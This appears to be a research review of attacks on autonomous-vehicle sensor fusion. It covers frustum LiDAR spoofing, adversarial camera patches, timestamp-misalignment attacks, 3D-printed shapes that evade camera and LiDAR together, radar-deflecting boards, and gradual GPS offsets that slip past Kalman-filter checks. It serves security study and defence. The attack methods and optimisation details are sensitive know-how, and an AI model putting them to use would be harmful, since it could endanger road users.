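A camera measures a car's direction precisely but its distance only roughly. An attacker who spoofs the LiDAR can therefore place false points in the same direction at a different distance, and the camera image may not contradict them. Early fusion can fail even when the sensors' data don't match, because a disturbance in one sensor's data directly changes the merged features.

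### False points in line with a real car

A camera maps a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z to the image coordinates

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves u and v unchanged, so each pixel corresponds to a straight line running out from the camera. A detection box therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region with its tip at the camera, known as the frustum. The detected object could be anywhere along it.

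Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced the frustum attack, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. The attacker needs to know roughly where a real car is, but nothing about the target's software. With a real car 20 m ahead, the attack works as follows:

1. The camera detector draws a box around the car, which defines a frustum.
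2. The attacker's laser adds a cluster of LiDAR points in the same direction, 40 m away.
3. The fusion program projects the points into the image. They fall inside the box, so they count as evidence for the car that the camera detected.
4. The program takes the label and direction from the camera and the distance from the false points, and the scene model shows a car at 40 m.

Many of the real car's points remain, so in the last step the system may report a second car as well as the real one, or it may lose the real one.

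Only the LiDAR measures distance directly, so the two sensors are less redundant than they look. In the power-grid theorem, an error of the form Hc leaves the residual unchanged. If the camera measures only direction, its row of H has a zero for distance. An error in the LiDAR distance alone then has the form Hc, so the attacker doesn't need a matching error in the camera.

In practice, the image does contain some information about distance, because a car looks smaller when it is farther away. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, and the car is straight ahead, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall. The table compares the real car's box with the boxes that a false car of the same size would have:

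| Distance | Size in the image | Overlap with the real car's box |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m (real car) | 90 × 75 pixels | 100% |
| 28 m | 64 × 54 pixels | 51% |
| 40 m | 45 × 37.5 pixels | 25% |

The camera is level with the car's roof, so the top of every box lies on the horizon and each smaller box fits inside the larger ones. A late-fusion program that requires 50% overlap would reject the false car at 40 m but accept it at 28 m. A program that checks only whether LiDAR points fall inside the camera's box would accept it at either distance. At 40 m the frustum is 3.6 m wide, twice the width of the car, so the attacker doesn't have to aim exactly.

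### Tests on eight perception algorithms

Hallyburton and colleagues tested three algorithms that use only LiDAR (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) and five that combine LiDAR with a camera. Two of the five, Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet, look for objects only inside the frustums of camera detections. AVOD and EPNet merge features from the two sensors, and the driving system Baidu Apollo combines each sensor's separate detections.

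For all the algorithms except Apollo, the researchers added simulated false points to KITTI, a public set of recorded drives. They varied the number of points from 2 to 200, the most that earlier experiments had injected, and placed them from 10 m in front of a real car to 30 m behind it. This produced more than 75 million attacks.

They also tried false points shaped like a car but placed without regard to the camera image. These generally fooled Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD in less than 5% of cases. EPNet was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

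Frustum attacks were far more effective. For nearly every car 15 to 40 m away, at least one combination of the number of spoofed points and their distance created a false object, whichever of the seven algorithms the researchers used. At 35 m, some combination also made the real car disappear in about half of cases for every algorithm except EPNet.

These figures count a car as vulnerable if any of the many combinations worked, so they are not average success rates. An attacker on the road can't try every combination on the same car at the same moment. The results suggest that the attacker needs little precision. A loose random cluster worked about as well as points tracing a car's outline, and the average minimum number of points needed was usually below 20. In one example, 20 random points 7 m behind a car made Frustum-PointNet put the car at the false location, although 238 real points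 marked the true one. The researchers did not establish why the area behind a car is so vulnerable.

Defences against LiDAR spoofing failed to stop most frustum attacks. CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it and hit something behind. But a real car blocks most of the pulses that would pass through a false car behind it, and at least 99.7% of the frustum attacks on the four fusion algorithms still worked. Shadow-Catcher looks for the empty region, or shadow, that a solid object leaves in the point cloud. Between 58% and 91% of the attacks still worked against it, and it wrongly rejected at least 64% of real objects.

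Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild these defences because no code was available. Their version of Shadow-Catcher performed worse than the original developers had reported. Hallyburton's team says this is partly because the original test used the true positions of objects, which a real car doesn't have.

Hallyburton and colleagues did not test another defence, LIFE, which compares LiDAR data with images from a stereo camera. A stereo camera measures distance, so its data could in principle contradict the false points. They argue that LIFE would still miss the attack because it checks only a small set of image features. LIFE's developers had listed false points behind or very near real objects as a common cause of failure.

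### Moving a track over several seconds

Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether the false detections would persist through tracking by passing Frustum-PointNet's output to a standard gated tracker five times a second.

In one case, a car was stopped 35 m away at a junction. The researchers injected ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds. The clusters started behind the car and moved towards the victim faster and faster. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted a collision in just over a second.

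In another case, the victim was following a car on a motorway at 25 m/s and already had a reliable track of it. Five false clusters over one second, each slightly farther away than the last, made that car seem to accelerate away, although the gap had not changed. A cruise control that relied on this track would speed up towards the real car. Because the steps were small, the false detections stayed within the gate, as they would if both sensors were shifted gradually.

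The researchers also added false points in front of a car in data from a driving simulator. Apollo detected a new object and commanded emergency braking. They ran Apollo on recorded data and replayed its commands afterwards, so this was not a closed-loop test.

In a hardware test of the frustum attack, researchers used a stationary Velodyne VLP-16 and moved a cluster of false points closer and farther away in line with another car. Sato and colleagues later tested nine LiDARs and could inject a chosen shape only into the VLP-16. A frustum attack doesn't need an exact shape, but timing randomization would break up even a loose cluster. The high success rates on recorded data therefore apply only to cars whose LiDAR allows this kind of injection.

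### How a patch on the road can hide nearby cars

In a frustum attack, the false data match the other sensor. Early fusion can also fail when they don't match, and Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, explain why with a simplified network. It has two image features, a₁ and a₂, and three LiDAR features, b₁ to b₃, and it calculates each fused feature as a weighted sum:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃.

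If a pattern in the image changes the image feature a₁ by Δ, the fused feature cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The LiDAR features are still correct, but every fused feature with a nonzero weight on a₁ is wrong. Later layers receive only the sums, which don't show whether the image and the LiDAR data disagreed.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, had already fooled a fusion network by changing only its camera images. Cheng and colleagues tested six newer fusion networks and, for comparison, the camera-only network BEVFormer. Their white-box attack uses printed patterns optimised to lower the networks' confidence in real objects.

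They tested two kinds of patch on images from nuScenes, another public set of recorded drives. One was a simulated 2 by 2.5 m patch on the road, 7 m in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. They optimised it on the first half of the scene and tested it on the second half. The other was a 1 by 1 m patch on the back of a vehicle ahead. In the table, accuracy means mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that covers all types of object. The last two columns give the confidence score for the vehicle carrying the patch. The researchers ignored detections scoring below 0.3.

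| Network | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, patch on road | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
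| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The fall from 0.824 to 0.353 highlighted in the paper's summary is for BEVFusion-PKU alone. The road patch also reduced the accuracy of BEVFusion-MIT, a separate network with a similar name, but hardly affected the other four networks. The patch on the vehicle worked on all six but affected only the vehicle that carried it.

The camera adds little to BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy under normal conditions. On the full dataset, the network scored 0.679 with both sensors and 0.649 when trained on LiDAR alone. Yet an attack on the camera images cut its accuracy in the test scene by more than half, so a sensor's contribution in normal driving is a poor guide to how much damage an attack on it can do.

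Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to how they process images. Both BEVFusion networks use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image, so a pattern on the road can affect the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. Most of the others use convolutional networks, which mainly combine neighbouring pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the image areas most sensitive to changes were concentrated more on the objects.

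The road patch works only at short range. In tests on BEVFusion-PKU with a larger patch, accuracy fell by 59% to 71% when the patch was 7 to 9 m away, but by only 0.3% at 10 m. A moving car would have little time to react to anything that close, so the patch mainly endangers cars that are stopping or setting off, for example at a junction with pedestrians.

In a physical test, the researchers used a phone to photograph a printed patch and three people, then replaced the front camera's images in the recorded data with these photographs. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which other people stood in similar positions, and no car drove through the scene.

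The attack is also less suited to late fusion, which Apollo and Autoware use. In late fusion, a patch would affect only the camera's detections, and the result would depend on how much weight the system gives them. Cheng and colleagues point out that a program could detect that the sensors disagree but might not be able to determine which one to rely on.

### Camera and radar under attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* compares attacks on each sensor in five fusion algorithms, two that detect objects and three that estimate the distance to every part of the image. The study applied eight kinds of image distortion, mostly blur, and three kinds of radar error to nuScenes data, changing only one sensor at a time.

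The distortions are much simpler than the patches because they were not optimised against the algorithms. Some correspond to known physical attacks, such as using sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and cause motion blur.

The next table shows the change in accuracy for the object detectors and the change in average error for the distance estimators. Lower accuracy and higher error are both harmful, but the two percentages can't be compared because they measure different things.

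| Algorithm | What it measures | Camera: strongest vertical blur | Radar: distances wrong by 200% | Radar: 70% of points missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Objects | Accuracy −25% | Accuracy −4% | Accuracy −3% |
| CRN | Objects | Accuracy −25% | Accuracy −8% | Accuracy −3% |
| RC-PDA | Distance | Error +175% | Error +21% | Error +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance | Error +412% | Error +13% | Error +3% |
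| DORN | Distance | Error +333% | Error +17% | Error +2% |

(The study gives two sets of camera results for RC-PDA; the table shows the set with the lower error before the attack.)

For each algorithm, the camera attack did far more damage than either radar attack. Even the weakest of the three vertical blur settings raised Cam&mmWave's error by 251%. According to the study, this is because radar data are sparse and the algorithms use them mainly to supplement the camera. The object detectors typically find candidates in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate and give doubtful points little weight.

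This filtering makes the algorithms robust to false radar data but dependent on the camera. When the camera image was blurred, the algorithms lost accuracy even though the radar data was correct.

The radar attacks may also have had little effect partly because they were designed to degrade performance in general, not to create a particular false object. The study mentions another algorithm that uses frustums to match radar points with objects in the image. False radar points placed inside a real car's frustum might pass this filter, as false LiDAR points did, but the study did not test this.

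### Genuine data with the wrong time

Fusion also treats the data it combines as describing the same moment. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) notes that this is not quite true even in normal operation, because a camera captures an image at one instant while a spinning LiDAR takes time to complete a scan. As the car moves, some LiDAR points are matched with the wrong pixels, and attacks can exploit these errors.

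*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that makes such errors larger. Each sensor timestamps its data, and the fusion program pairs an image with a LiDAR scan if their timestamps are close enough, for example within 0.1 seconds. An attacker who changes the timestamps can make the program pair a new image with an old scan. A check on each sensor's data alone may find nothing wrong, because both the image and the scan are genuine.

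In tests on recorded drives, delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced the accuracy score of MVXNet, an early-fusion detector, from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera had almost no effect. In BEVFusion, a one-frame LiDAR delay reduced the score for cars from 88.8 to 30.5, while a one-frame camera delay lowered it by only 7.4%. With both sensors one frame late, the score was 9.6.

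These falls reflect misplaced boxes as well as missed cars, so they don't mean that the detectors missed nearly every car. MVXNet's LiDAR data came from KITTI, which has about ten scans a second, so a car approaching at 10 m/s moves about 1 m between scans. KITTI's usual test for cars requires a 70% overlap with the true box, which a box 1 m out of place on an ordinary car fails. Shahriar and colleagues show that some objects disappeared altogether, while the boxes for others shifted towards the objects' earlier positions.

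For MMF-JDT, a network that also tracks objects, the camera's timing mattered more. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered the network's tracking score by 73%. When the researchers delayed both sensors by the same five frames, the score fell by only 1.4%, whereas random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5%. The equal delays kept the sensors matched and the frames in order, so the tracker worked almost normally on data half a second old. In that time, a car approaching at 10 m/s travels 5 m.

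Shahriar and colleagues also simulated the attack on a car driven by Autoware, replacing new LiDAR scans with old ones. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The simulated car's only camera was for traffic lights, so these runs show the effect of outdated LiDAR data but don't show that the system fails to notice a conflict with a camera.

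DejaVu requires access to the car's internal network, for example through a maintenance port or compromised software. An attacker at the roadside wouldn't normally have this access. The researchers showed on a small network of computers that false time signals can cause the mismatch, but did not test a real car.

They also built a detector that compares camera and LiDAR features over three successive pairs. Given one normal and one attacked sample, it would rate the attacked one as more suspicious about 97% to 99% of the time for constant delays and 88% to 92% for random ones. Random delays are harder to distinguish from ordinary timing variation.

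### When a second sensor reduces the damage

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that networks combining a camera and LiDAR resisted attacks on one sensor better than networks with only that sensor. Fusion also helped against the patch on a vehicle in Cheng and colleagues' results, but only slightly. The patch lowered the vehicle's score by 90% in the camera-only network and by an average of 79% in the fusion networks. All six fusion networks still gave the vehicle a score below the detection threshold.

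The road patch failed on four of the six fusion networks, but this is weaker evidence that fusion protects against attacks than it may seem. The patch also failed on the camera-only BEVFormer, so LiDAR data can't fully explain the failures.

Fusion helped most against false LiDAR points where the camera detected nothing. Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet never treat such points as a separate object, because they search only where the camera has detected one. LoGoNet, which Zhang and colleagues tested, doesn't require a camera detection and accepted phantom vehicles about as often as a LiDAR-only detector. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, because the hardest ones on LoGoNet used more false points.

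A network that requires a camera detection, like Frustum-PointNet, misses a real car if a patch hides it from the camera. Without that detection, the network has no frustum to search, however many LiDAR points the car returns. A rule that accepts an object from either sensor would keep the car, but it would also accept phantoms from either one.

Developers can also try adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to a network's training data. In the 2020 study, training against attacks on one sensor often made the network less robust to attacks on that sensor, and it also weakened the network against attacks on the other. The study cites earlier work in which training against attacks on both sensors at once protected against attacks on either.

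## Attacks that deceive every sensor at once

In most attacks on sensor fusion, at least one sensor still records the road correctly. Developers have relied on this because a fusion program could in principle use the correct sensor to overrule the false one. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang et al., 2021) challenged this premise with a removal attack called MSF-ADV, where MSF stands for "multi-sensor fusion". The attack uses one object, such as a traffic cone, shaped so that both the camera and LiDAR detectors miss it.

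A sticker changes an object's colours but barely affects its LiDAR points. Laser spoofing changes the points, but nobody had shown that it could also fool a camera detector. Combining these earlier attacks would have been difficult because the attacker would have had to coordinate them while the car was moving. Attacks that deceive every sensor at once are still uncommon in research. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven attack sensor fusion, and some of those manipulate just one sensor.

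### Why shape affects both sensors

A dent in an object's surface moves the LiDAR points that fall on it. The dent also changes the camera image, even if the object's colour stays the same, because it alters the object's outline and how much light each part reflects towards the camera. Cao and colleagues deliberately left the colour unchanged, since odd colours would look suspicious and are hard to print accurately.

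The camera still records the cone and the laser pulses still bounce off it, but neither neural network recognises an object in the data. Both detectors then report an empty lane, so the fusion program has no disagreement to resolve.

### Optimising the shape

The search starts with a computer model of a normal object. Its surface is a mesh of small flat faces, and the corners where they meet are called vertices. The search moves the vertices to minimise

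average over positions t of [Lₐ(t(S′)) + λLᵣ(S′, S)],

where S is the normal object and S′ is the altered one. Lₐ measures how confidently the detectors find S′ at position t. Lᵣ, with weight λ, penalises shapes that are hard to print. No vertex may move more than 2 cm along any of the three axes.

A program repeats four steps:

1. It places the object at a random angle and position, 5 to 35 m ahead of the car.
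2. It calculates where laser pulses would hit the object and adds those points to a recorded LiDAR scan. It also draws the object into the matching camera image, using the calibration matrix to put it in the same place.
3. It runs both detectors and adds their confidence scores for the object.
4. It calculates how moving each vertex would change the total, then moves the vertices to reduce it.

Cao and colleagues attacked the late fusion used in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which combines the two detectors' results by fixed rules. The search for an attack does not need to include these rules, because they cannot restore an object that neither detector finds.

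The fourth step is difficult for LiDAR because many detectors divide space into cells and count the points in each one. Moving a point slightly usually leaves the counts unchanged, but they jump when the point crosses a cell boundary. The counts therefore don't indicate which way to move a vertex during the search.

Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a point is in a cell with a smooth weight. For a cell one unit wide, the weight along each axis is

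w(D) = ½ − ½ tanh[μ(D − ½)],

where D is the point's distance from the cell's centre along that axis and μ controls how sharply the weight falls at the boundary. Multiplying the weights for the three axes gives the point's contribution to the count. Suppose a point is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 units from the centre along the three axes. It is inside the cell, so its contribution should be 1. A simpler weight, 1 − D, would give 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, whereas the smooth weight with μ = 100 gives almost exactly 1.

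In 20 test scenes, the attack succeeded every time with μ at 100, 75% of the time with μ at 10, and 60% of the time with μ at 1,000. A low μ makes the count inaccurate, while a very high one leaves almost no slope for the search to follow.

The printing penalty keeps the surface smooth by encouraging neighbouring vertices to move together. It also keeps the object from extending below the road. Without smoothing, 89% of the altered cone's faces cut through other faces, which would require a more precise printer. Smoothing reduced that share to 14% without lowering the success rate.

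Each vertex could move up to 2 cm along each axis, or about 3.5 cm in total. The cone's vertices moved 3.3 cm on average, close to that limit. The attack still succeeded in 93% of cases with a limit of 1 cm per axis, and in 76% with a limit of 0.5 cm. Random dents of similar size worked in only 8% of cases, so most of the effect came from the optimisation.

Cao and colleagues showed 105 people pictures of cones on a road to test whether drivers would be suspicious of the altered cone. About 60% accepted it as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the normal cone and more than for two cones with ordinary damage. But 40% rejected the normal cone, so the pictures may not have looked very realistic.

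### Four tests of MSF-ADV

Cao and colleagues tested different parts of the attack separately:

| Test | Object | Sensor data | Result with altered object | Result with normal object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | Simulated cone, bench and toy car | Recorded camera and LiDAR data | Both detectors missed it in 91–100% of scenes | Always detected |
| Road | Printed 75 cm cube | Real LiDAR on a car | Missed in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 15 of 99 frames |
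| Miniature road | Printed cone, scale 1:6.67 | Real camera and LiDAR | Missed at 17 or 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 4 or 1 of 20 positions |
| Driving simulator | Simulated cone | Simulated camera and LiDAR | Collision in 100 of 100 runs | No collision in 100 runs |

For the first test, the researchers used 100 KITTI scenes for each type of object and placed the object 7 m ahead, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph. They combined two LiDAR networks from different versions of Apollo with two camera networks. The cone and the bench escaped detection in every scene. The toy car, which was big enough for a child to sit in, escaped detection in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the networks. The researchers had chosen scenes in which the detectors always found the normal object, so the new shape caused the misses.

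The altered cone also worked at other distances, with an average success rate above 95% between 5 and 35 m. When the search didn't vary the cone's position, the rate was about 80%.

Only the road test used a full-size printed object. The object was a cube instead of a cone, and the test used an older Apollo network. It did not include a camera because the researchers lost access to the car before they could test both sensors. The test therefore shows that a printed shape can evade a real LiDAR detector, but not that a camera would have missed the cube too. The 108 frames came from drives around the same cube, so they are not independent trials.

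The miniature test used a phone camera and a Velodyne VLP-16 LiDAR. The cone was about 15 cm tall and stood on a road printed on paper, and software enlarged the point cloud to full scale. The altered cone evaded both detectors at 18 of 20 positions. With an older LiDAR network, for which the researchers had not optimised the shape, it evaded detection at 17. The system using that network also missed the normal cone at four positions, so the altered shape may not have caused all 17 misses.

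The positions corresponded to only 3 to 3.5 m at full scale, less than half the braking distance at 25 mph. The miniature test shows that the effect can survive printing and real sensors, but it does not show that the effect works at distances where a car at that speed could still stop after detecting the cone.

In a closed-loop simulator test, Apollo drove a car towards the altered cone at 30 km/h. Both detectors missed the cone in every frame, so later stages never received a detection that could have prompted braking. All 100 runs took place on the same road, with small differences in timing and path. The attack was reliable there, but the runs don't show that it would work on every road.

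None of the tests combined a full-size printed object, both sensors and a self-driving car. Hitting an ordinary plastic cone might do little damage, so Cao and colleagues assume the attacker makes the cone heavy or uses it to hide another hazard.

### What the attacker has to know

MSF-ADV is a white-box attack, so the attacker must know the internals of the car's system. Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker could get this knowledge by targeting open-source software or by buying a car and reverse-engineering its system. The attack also requires camera and LiDAR recordings from the target road.

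They also tested whether a toy car optimised for one combination of networks would fool the others, and it did in about 75% of cases on average. But the four combinations share networks, so in eight of the twelve transfers between them only the camera network or only the LiDAR network changes, and the attacker still knows the other. Success against other public networks can also be a poor predictor of success against commercial cars, as the tests of sign attacks showed.

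Two simple defences helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the altered cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the detectors miss the normal cone. Retraining a camera network on altered objects lowered the altered bench's success rate to 69%. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could probably optimise a shape that still worked.

A program that only groups nearby LiDAR points, as Autoware did in the laser spoofing tests, might still report that something is in the lane. It doesn't need to recognise the object, and the altered cone reflects laser pulses from almost the same places as a normal cone. Cao and colleagues tested only neural-network detectors.

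### Hiding a car from radar as well

Radar could also detect an object that the camera and LiDAR detectors miss, although Cao and colleagues warned that changes to the object's shape might affect radar too. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues later used two small boards to hide a car from all three sensors.

A radar program detects an object when its echo is stronger than a threshold based on the background noise. Smooth metal reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light. A metal surface between the radar and a car can therefore block part of the signal and, if angled correctly, deflect it away from the receiver. If the remaining echo falls below the threshold, the program no longer detects the car.

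The metal doesn't have to cover the whole car, because some parts of the car produce much more of the echo than others. Lowering the radar's detection threshold would make the car harder to hide, but the radar would also register more noise from trees, buildings and lamp posts, and the self-driving car might brake for no reason.

Each board has a metal surface to deflect the radar signal and a printed pattern to fool the camera detector. The board also adds some LiDAR points and blocks others, which can stop the LiDAR network from recognising the car. Its position strongly affects all three sensors, while its angle mainly affects the radar and its colours affect only the camera. The search first finds good positions, then adjusts the angles and colours and removes parts of the boards that contribute little. In simulations on 100 KITTI scenes, the optimised boards hid the car in 94% of cases,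 compared with 1% for boards in random positions.

For the road test, Zhu and colleagues fitted a Lincoln MKZ with a LiDAR, a camera and a 77 GHz radar. They drove it towards a Honda sedan from 30 m to 5 m away, at two locations. Drones held two boards near the Honda, with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre. In another test, the researchers mounted the boards on the car itself, disguised as an advertisement and part of a roof sign. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's detector found the car:

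| Test | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | At least one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drone attack (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards carried by drones (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Before the mounted attack (161 frames) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards mounted on the car (138 frames) | 6% | 1% | 0% | Not reported |

The drone attack succeeded in 90% of frames, with detection by even one sensor counted as a failure. It still did so when the boards were 15 cm and 12° out of place, and varying the speed from 5 to 20 mph made little difference.

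The few detections came late, all within 15 m of the car. At least one sensor detected it in 5% of frames between 10 and 15 m, and in 24% between 5 and 10 m. An approaching car at 20 mph travels from 10 m to 5 m away in 0.56 seconds. At ten frames a second, a 24% detection rate would give it only one or two detections in that time, which a tracker might dismiss as false alarms.

Zhu and colleagues passed the detection results to Apollo's planner. Without the attack, the planned path stopped 8 m before the Honda. With the attack, it led to a collision at both locations. The Lincoln did not drive itself in this test, so the evidence for a crash comes only from planning software.

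The attack is also white-box, and the attacker has to choose the place and simulate the approach in advance with data from similar sensors. This preparation is easier for an attacker who owns the parked car than for one who wants to hide a passing vehicle.

### How much fusion networks rely on one sensor

Zhu and colleagues simulated the attack on six other fusion systems. Each detected the car in every scene without the boards, and in 0% to 10% with them. The researchers also estimated how much each system relied on each sensor. They changed the boards' positions to influence the LiDAR, their angles for the radar and their colours for the camera, and measured how much the final confidence score changed. The table gives each sensor's share of the effect, including a late-fusion system called WBFusion:

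| System | Type of fusion | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | Features | 81% | 19% | Not used |
| Radarnet | Features | 90% | Not used | 10% |
| CRFNet | Features | Not used | 77% | 23% |
| LFusion | Features | Not used | 31% | 69% |
| RRPN | Cascaded | Not used | 1% | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 19% | 72% | 9% |

In cascaded fusion, one sensor's detections determine which regions of the other sensors' data the system searches for objects. RRPN uses radar to choose these regions, so the camera adds little protection when the radar misses a car. WBFusion relies on its sensors almost equally, so an attack on one or two of them may fail.

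The shares are rough estimates. Moving a board strongly affects the camera and radar as well as the LiDAR, so the method may attribute some of their influence to the LiDAR. An attack on a sensor with a small share can still succeed. The camera's share in BEVFusion is only 19%, but Cheng and colleagues hid a vehicle from the same network by changing only the image.

Zhu and colleagues tried retraining the detectors to depend less on the most vulnerable positions around a car. The attack still succeeded in half of the simulated cases.

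### A phantom in both camera and LiDAR data

An injection attack on two sensors has to make them agree on something that isn't there. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, proposed using an infrared projector to create a false pedestrian or car in the camera image while a second device injects matching LiDAR points. If the false object appears in the same place in both sensors' data, comparing them reveals no conflict, just as it would reveal none if both sensors measured 40 m to a car 30 m away.

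The proposed attack targets an early-fusion system that attaches image information to each LiDAR point. To match the two signals, the attacker has to estimate the camera's position relative to the LiDAR and synchronise them to within tens of milliseconds.

Khan and Hasan pasted pictures of objects into KITTI camera images and added matching clusters to the LiDAR data. They didn't build or test any attack hardware. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the right type of object near the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. Attacks succeeded in 176 of 200 scenes with a false car and 166 of 200 with a false pedestrian, for a total of 342 of 400 (85.5%).

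The median confidence was 0.79 for the successful cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians. Half of the accepted pedestrians therefore scored between 0.5 and 0.56, so a slightly higher threshold would have rejected many of them.

It is unclear whether the images contributed to these results. Khan and Hasan call their target a "pre-trained early-fusion pipeline" that uses PointPillars, a detector that normally uses only LiDAR data. But they don't name a network that extracts information from the image or explain how they trained PointPillars to use it. A standard PointPillars network has no input for such information, so developers would have to modify and retrain it. In one example, Khan and Hasan say the injected LiDAR points caused the system to detect a false pedestrian, and they don't mention a change to the image.

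Testing the two parts separately could have settled the question:

| Added to the scene | Expected success if the image matters | Expected success if only LiDAR points matter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image and points | High | High |
| Points only | Lower | Equally high |
| Image only | Possibly some | None |
| Image and points in different places | Lower | Equally high |

Khan and Hasan report results only for the first row, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The comparison would be especially useful on a network known to use both sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false LiDAR points placed without regard to the image rarely fooled three such networks. If adding a matching image raised the success rate on one of them, that would be evidence that agreement between the sensors made the attack work.

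The 85.5% may also depend more on the detector recognising familiar objects than on fusion. Khan and Hasan took the objects from KITTI training scenes, so PointPillars might already have learned from them if it was trained on the same scenes. Training on pasted objects could have had a similar effect, as Zhang and colleagues suspected for other detectors.

The underlying idea is still plausible, but the experiment assumes that the attacker has already produced matching signals on a road, which is the difficult part.

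Khan and colleagues describe a version of the experiment with a single scene and list several obstacles. Humidity, dust and sunlight weaken an infrared projection, but a beam that is too strong can saturate the camera. Car cameras also have filters that block most infrared light. A laser of one wavelength can't reproduce the natural colours of the pedestrian photographs that the researchers pasted in. The attacker also faces the same timing problem with LiDAR as in other injection attacks.

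## False vehicle position from fused localization

A self-driving car can detect every object around it correctly and still have a false scene model if its estimate of its own position is wrong. The car takes the shapes of lanes and the locations of traffic lights largely from a stored map, so a false position makes it follow the wrong part of that map. Localization, the computation of the car's position, has to be accurate to within centimetres because a car usually has less than a metre between its side and the lane line.

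No single sensor can locate the car accurately everywhere. Satellite positioning, such as GPS, gives an absolute position, but buildings reflect the signals. The car can also use its inertial sensors to calculate how far it has moved since its last known position. Khan and colleagues note that this method, called dead reckoning, takes over when GPS is missing, but its errors add up over time. LiDAR map matching shifts and rotates the current scan until it best fits a stored point cloud of the road. It works less well in rain or fog, or when the map is out of date.

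### The Kalman filter

Most systems combine these sources with a Kalman filter, a program that alternates between predicting the car's position and correcting the prediction. Take only the car's sideways position x, in metres from the lane centre. The inertial sensors provide the prediction x_pred. When a satellite or LiDAR position z arrives, the filter calculates

x_new = x_pred + K(z − x_pred).

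The difference in brackets is the residual. The gain K, between 0 and 1, is the share of the residual that the filter adds to its estimate. At K = 0 it ignores the measurement, and at K = 1 it adopts the measurement completely. With one quantity,

K = P/(P + R),

where P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. The less certain the filter is of its own prediction, the more a measurement moves it. If the prediction has a typical error of 0.1 m and the satellite position one of 0.2 m, K is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2.

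Before the correction, a test rejects measurements that are too far from the prediction. It accepts z only if

(z − x_pred)²/(P + R) ≤ 3.841,

a common threshold that rejects about 5% of correct measurements. In the example, it allows residuals of up to 0.44 m.

### Small offsets and a correct second source

Suppose the car is at the lane centre and, to keep the example simple, doesn't steer in response to its estimate. An attacker controls the car's satellite position fixes and places each one 0.4 m to the right of the filter's prediction. The uncertainties, and therefore K, stay the same.

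| Satellite update | Prediction | Spoofed position | Residual | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.08 m |
| 2 | 0.08 m | 0.48 m | 0.40 m | 0.16 m |
| 3 | 0.16 m | 0.56 m | 0.40 m | 0.24 m |
| 12 | 0.88 m | 1.28 m | 0.40 m | 0.96 m |

After 12 updates, the estimate is almost a metre wrong, although every measurement passed the test. A first spoofed position of 1.28 m would have failed. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) similarly contrasts one jump of 10 m with ten steps of 1 m, and describes gradual shifts as hard for traditional methods to detect.

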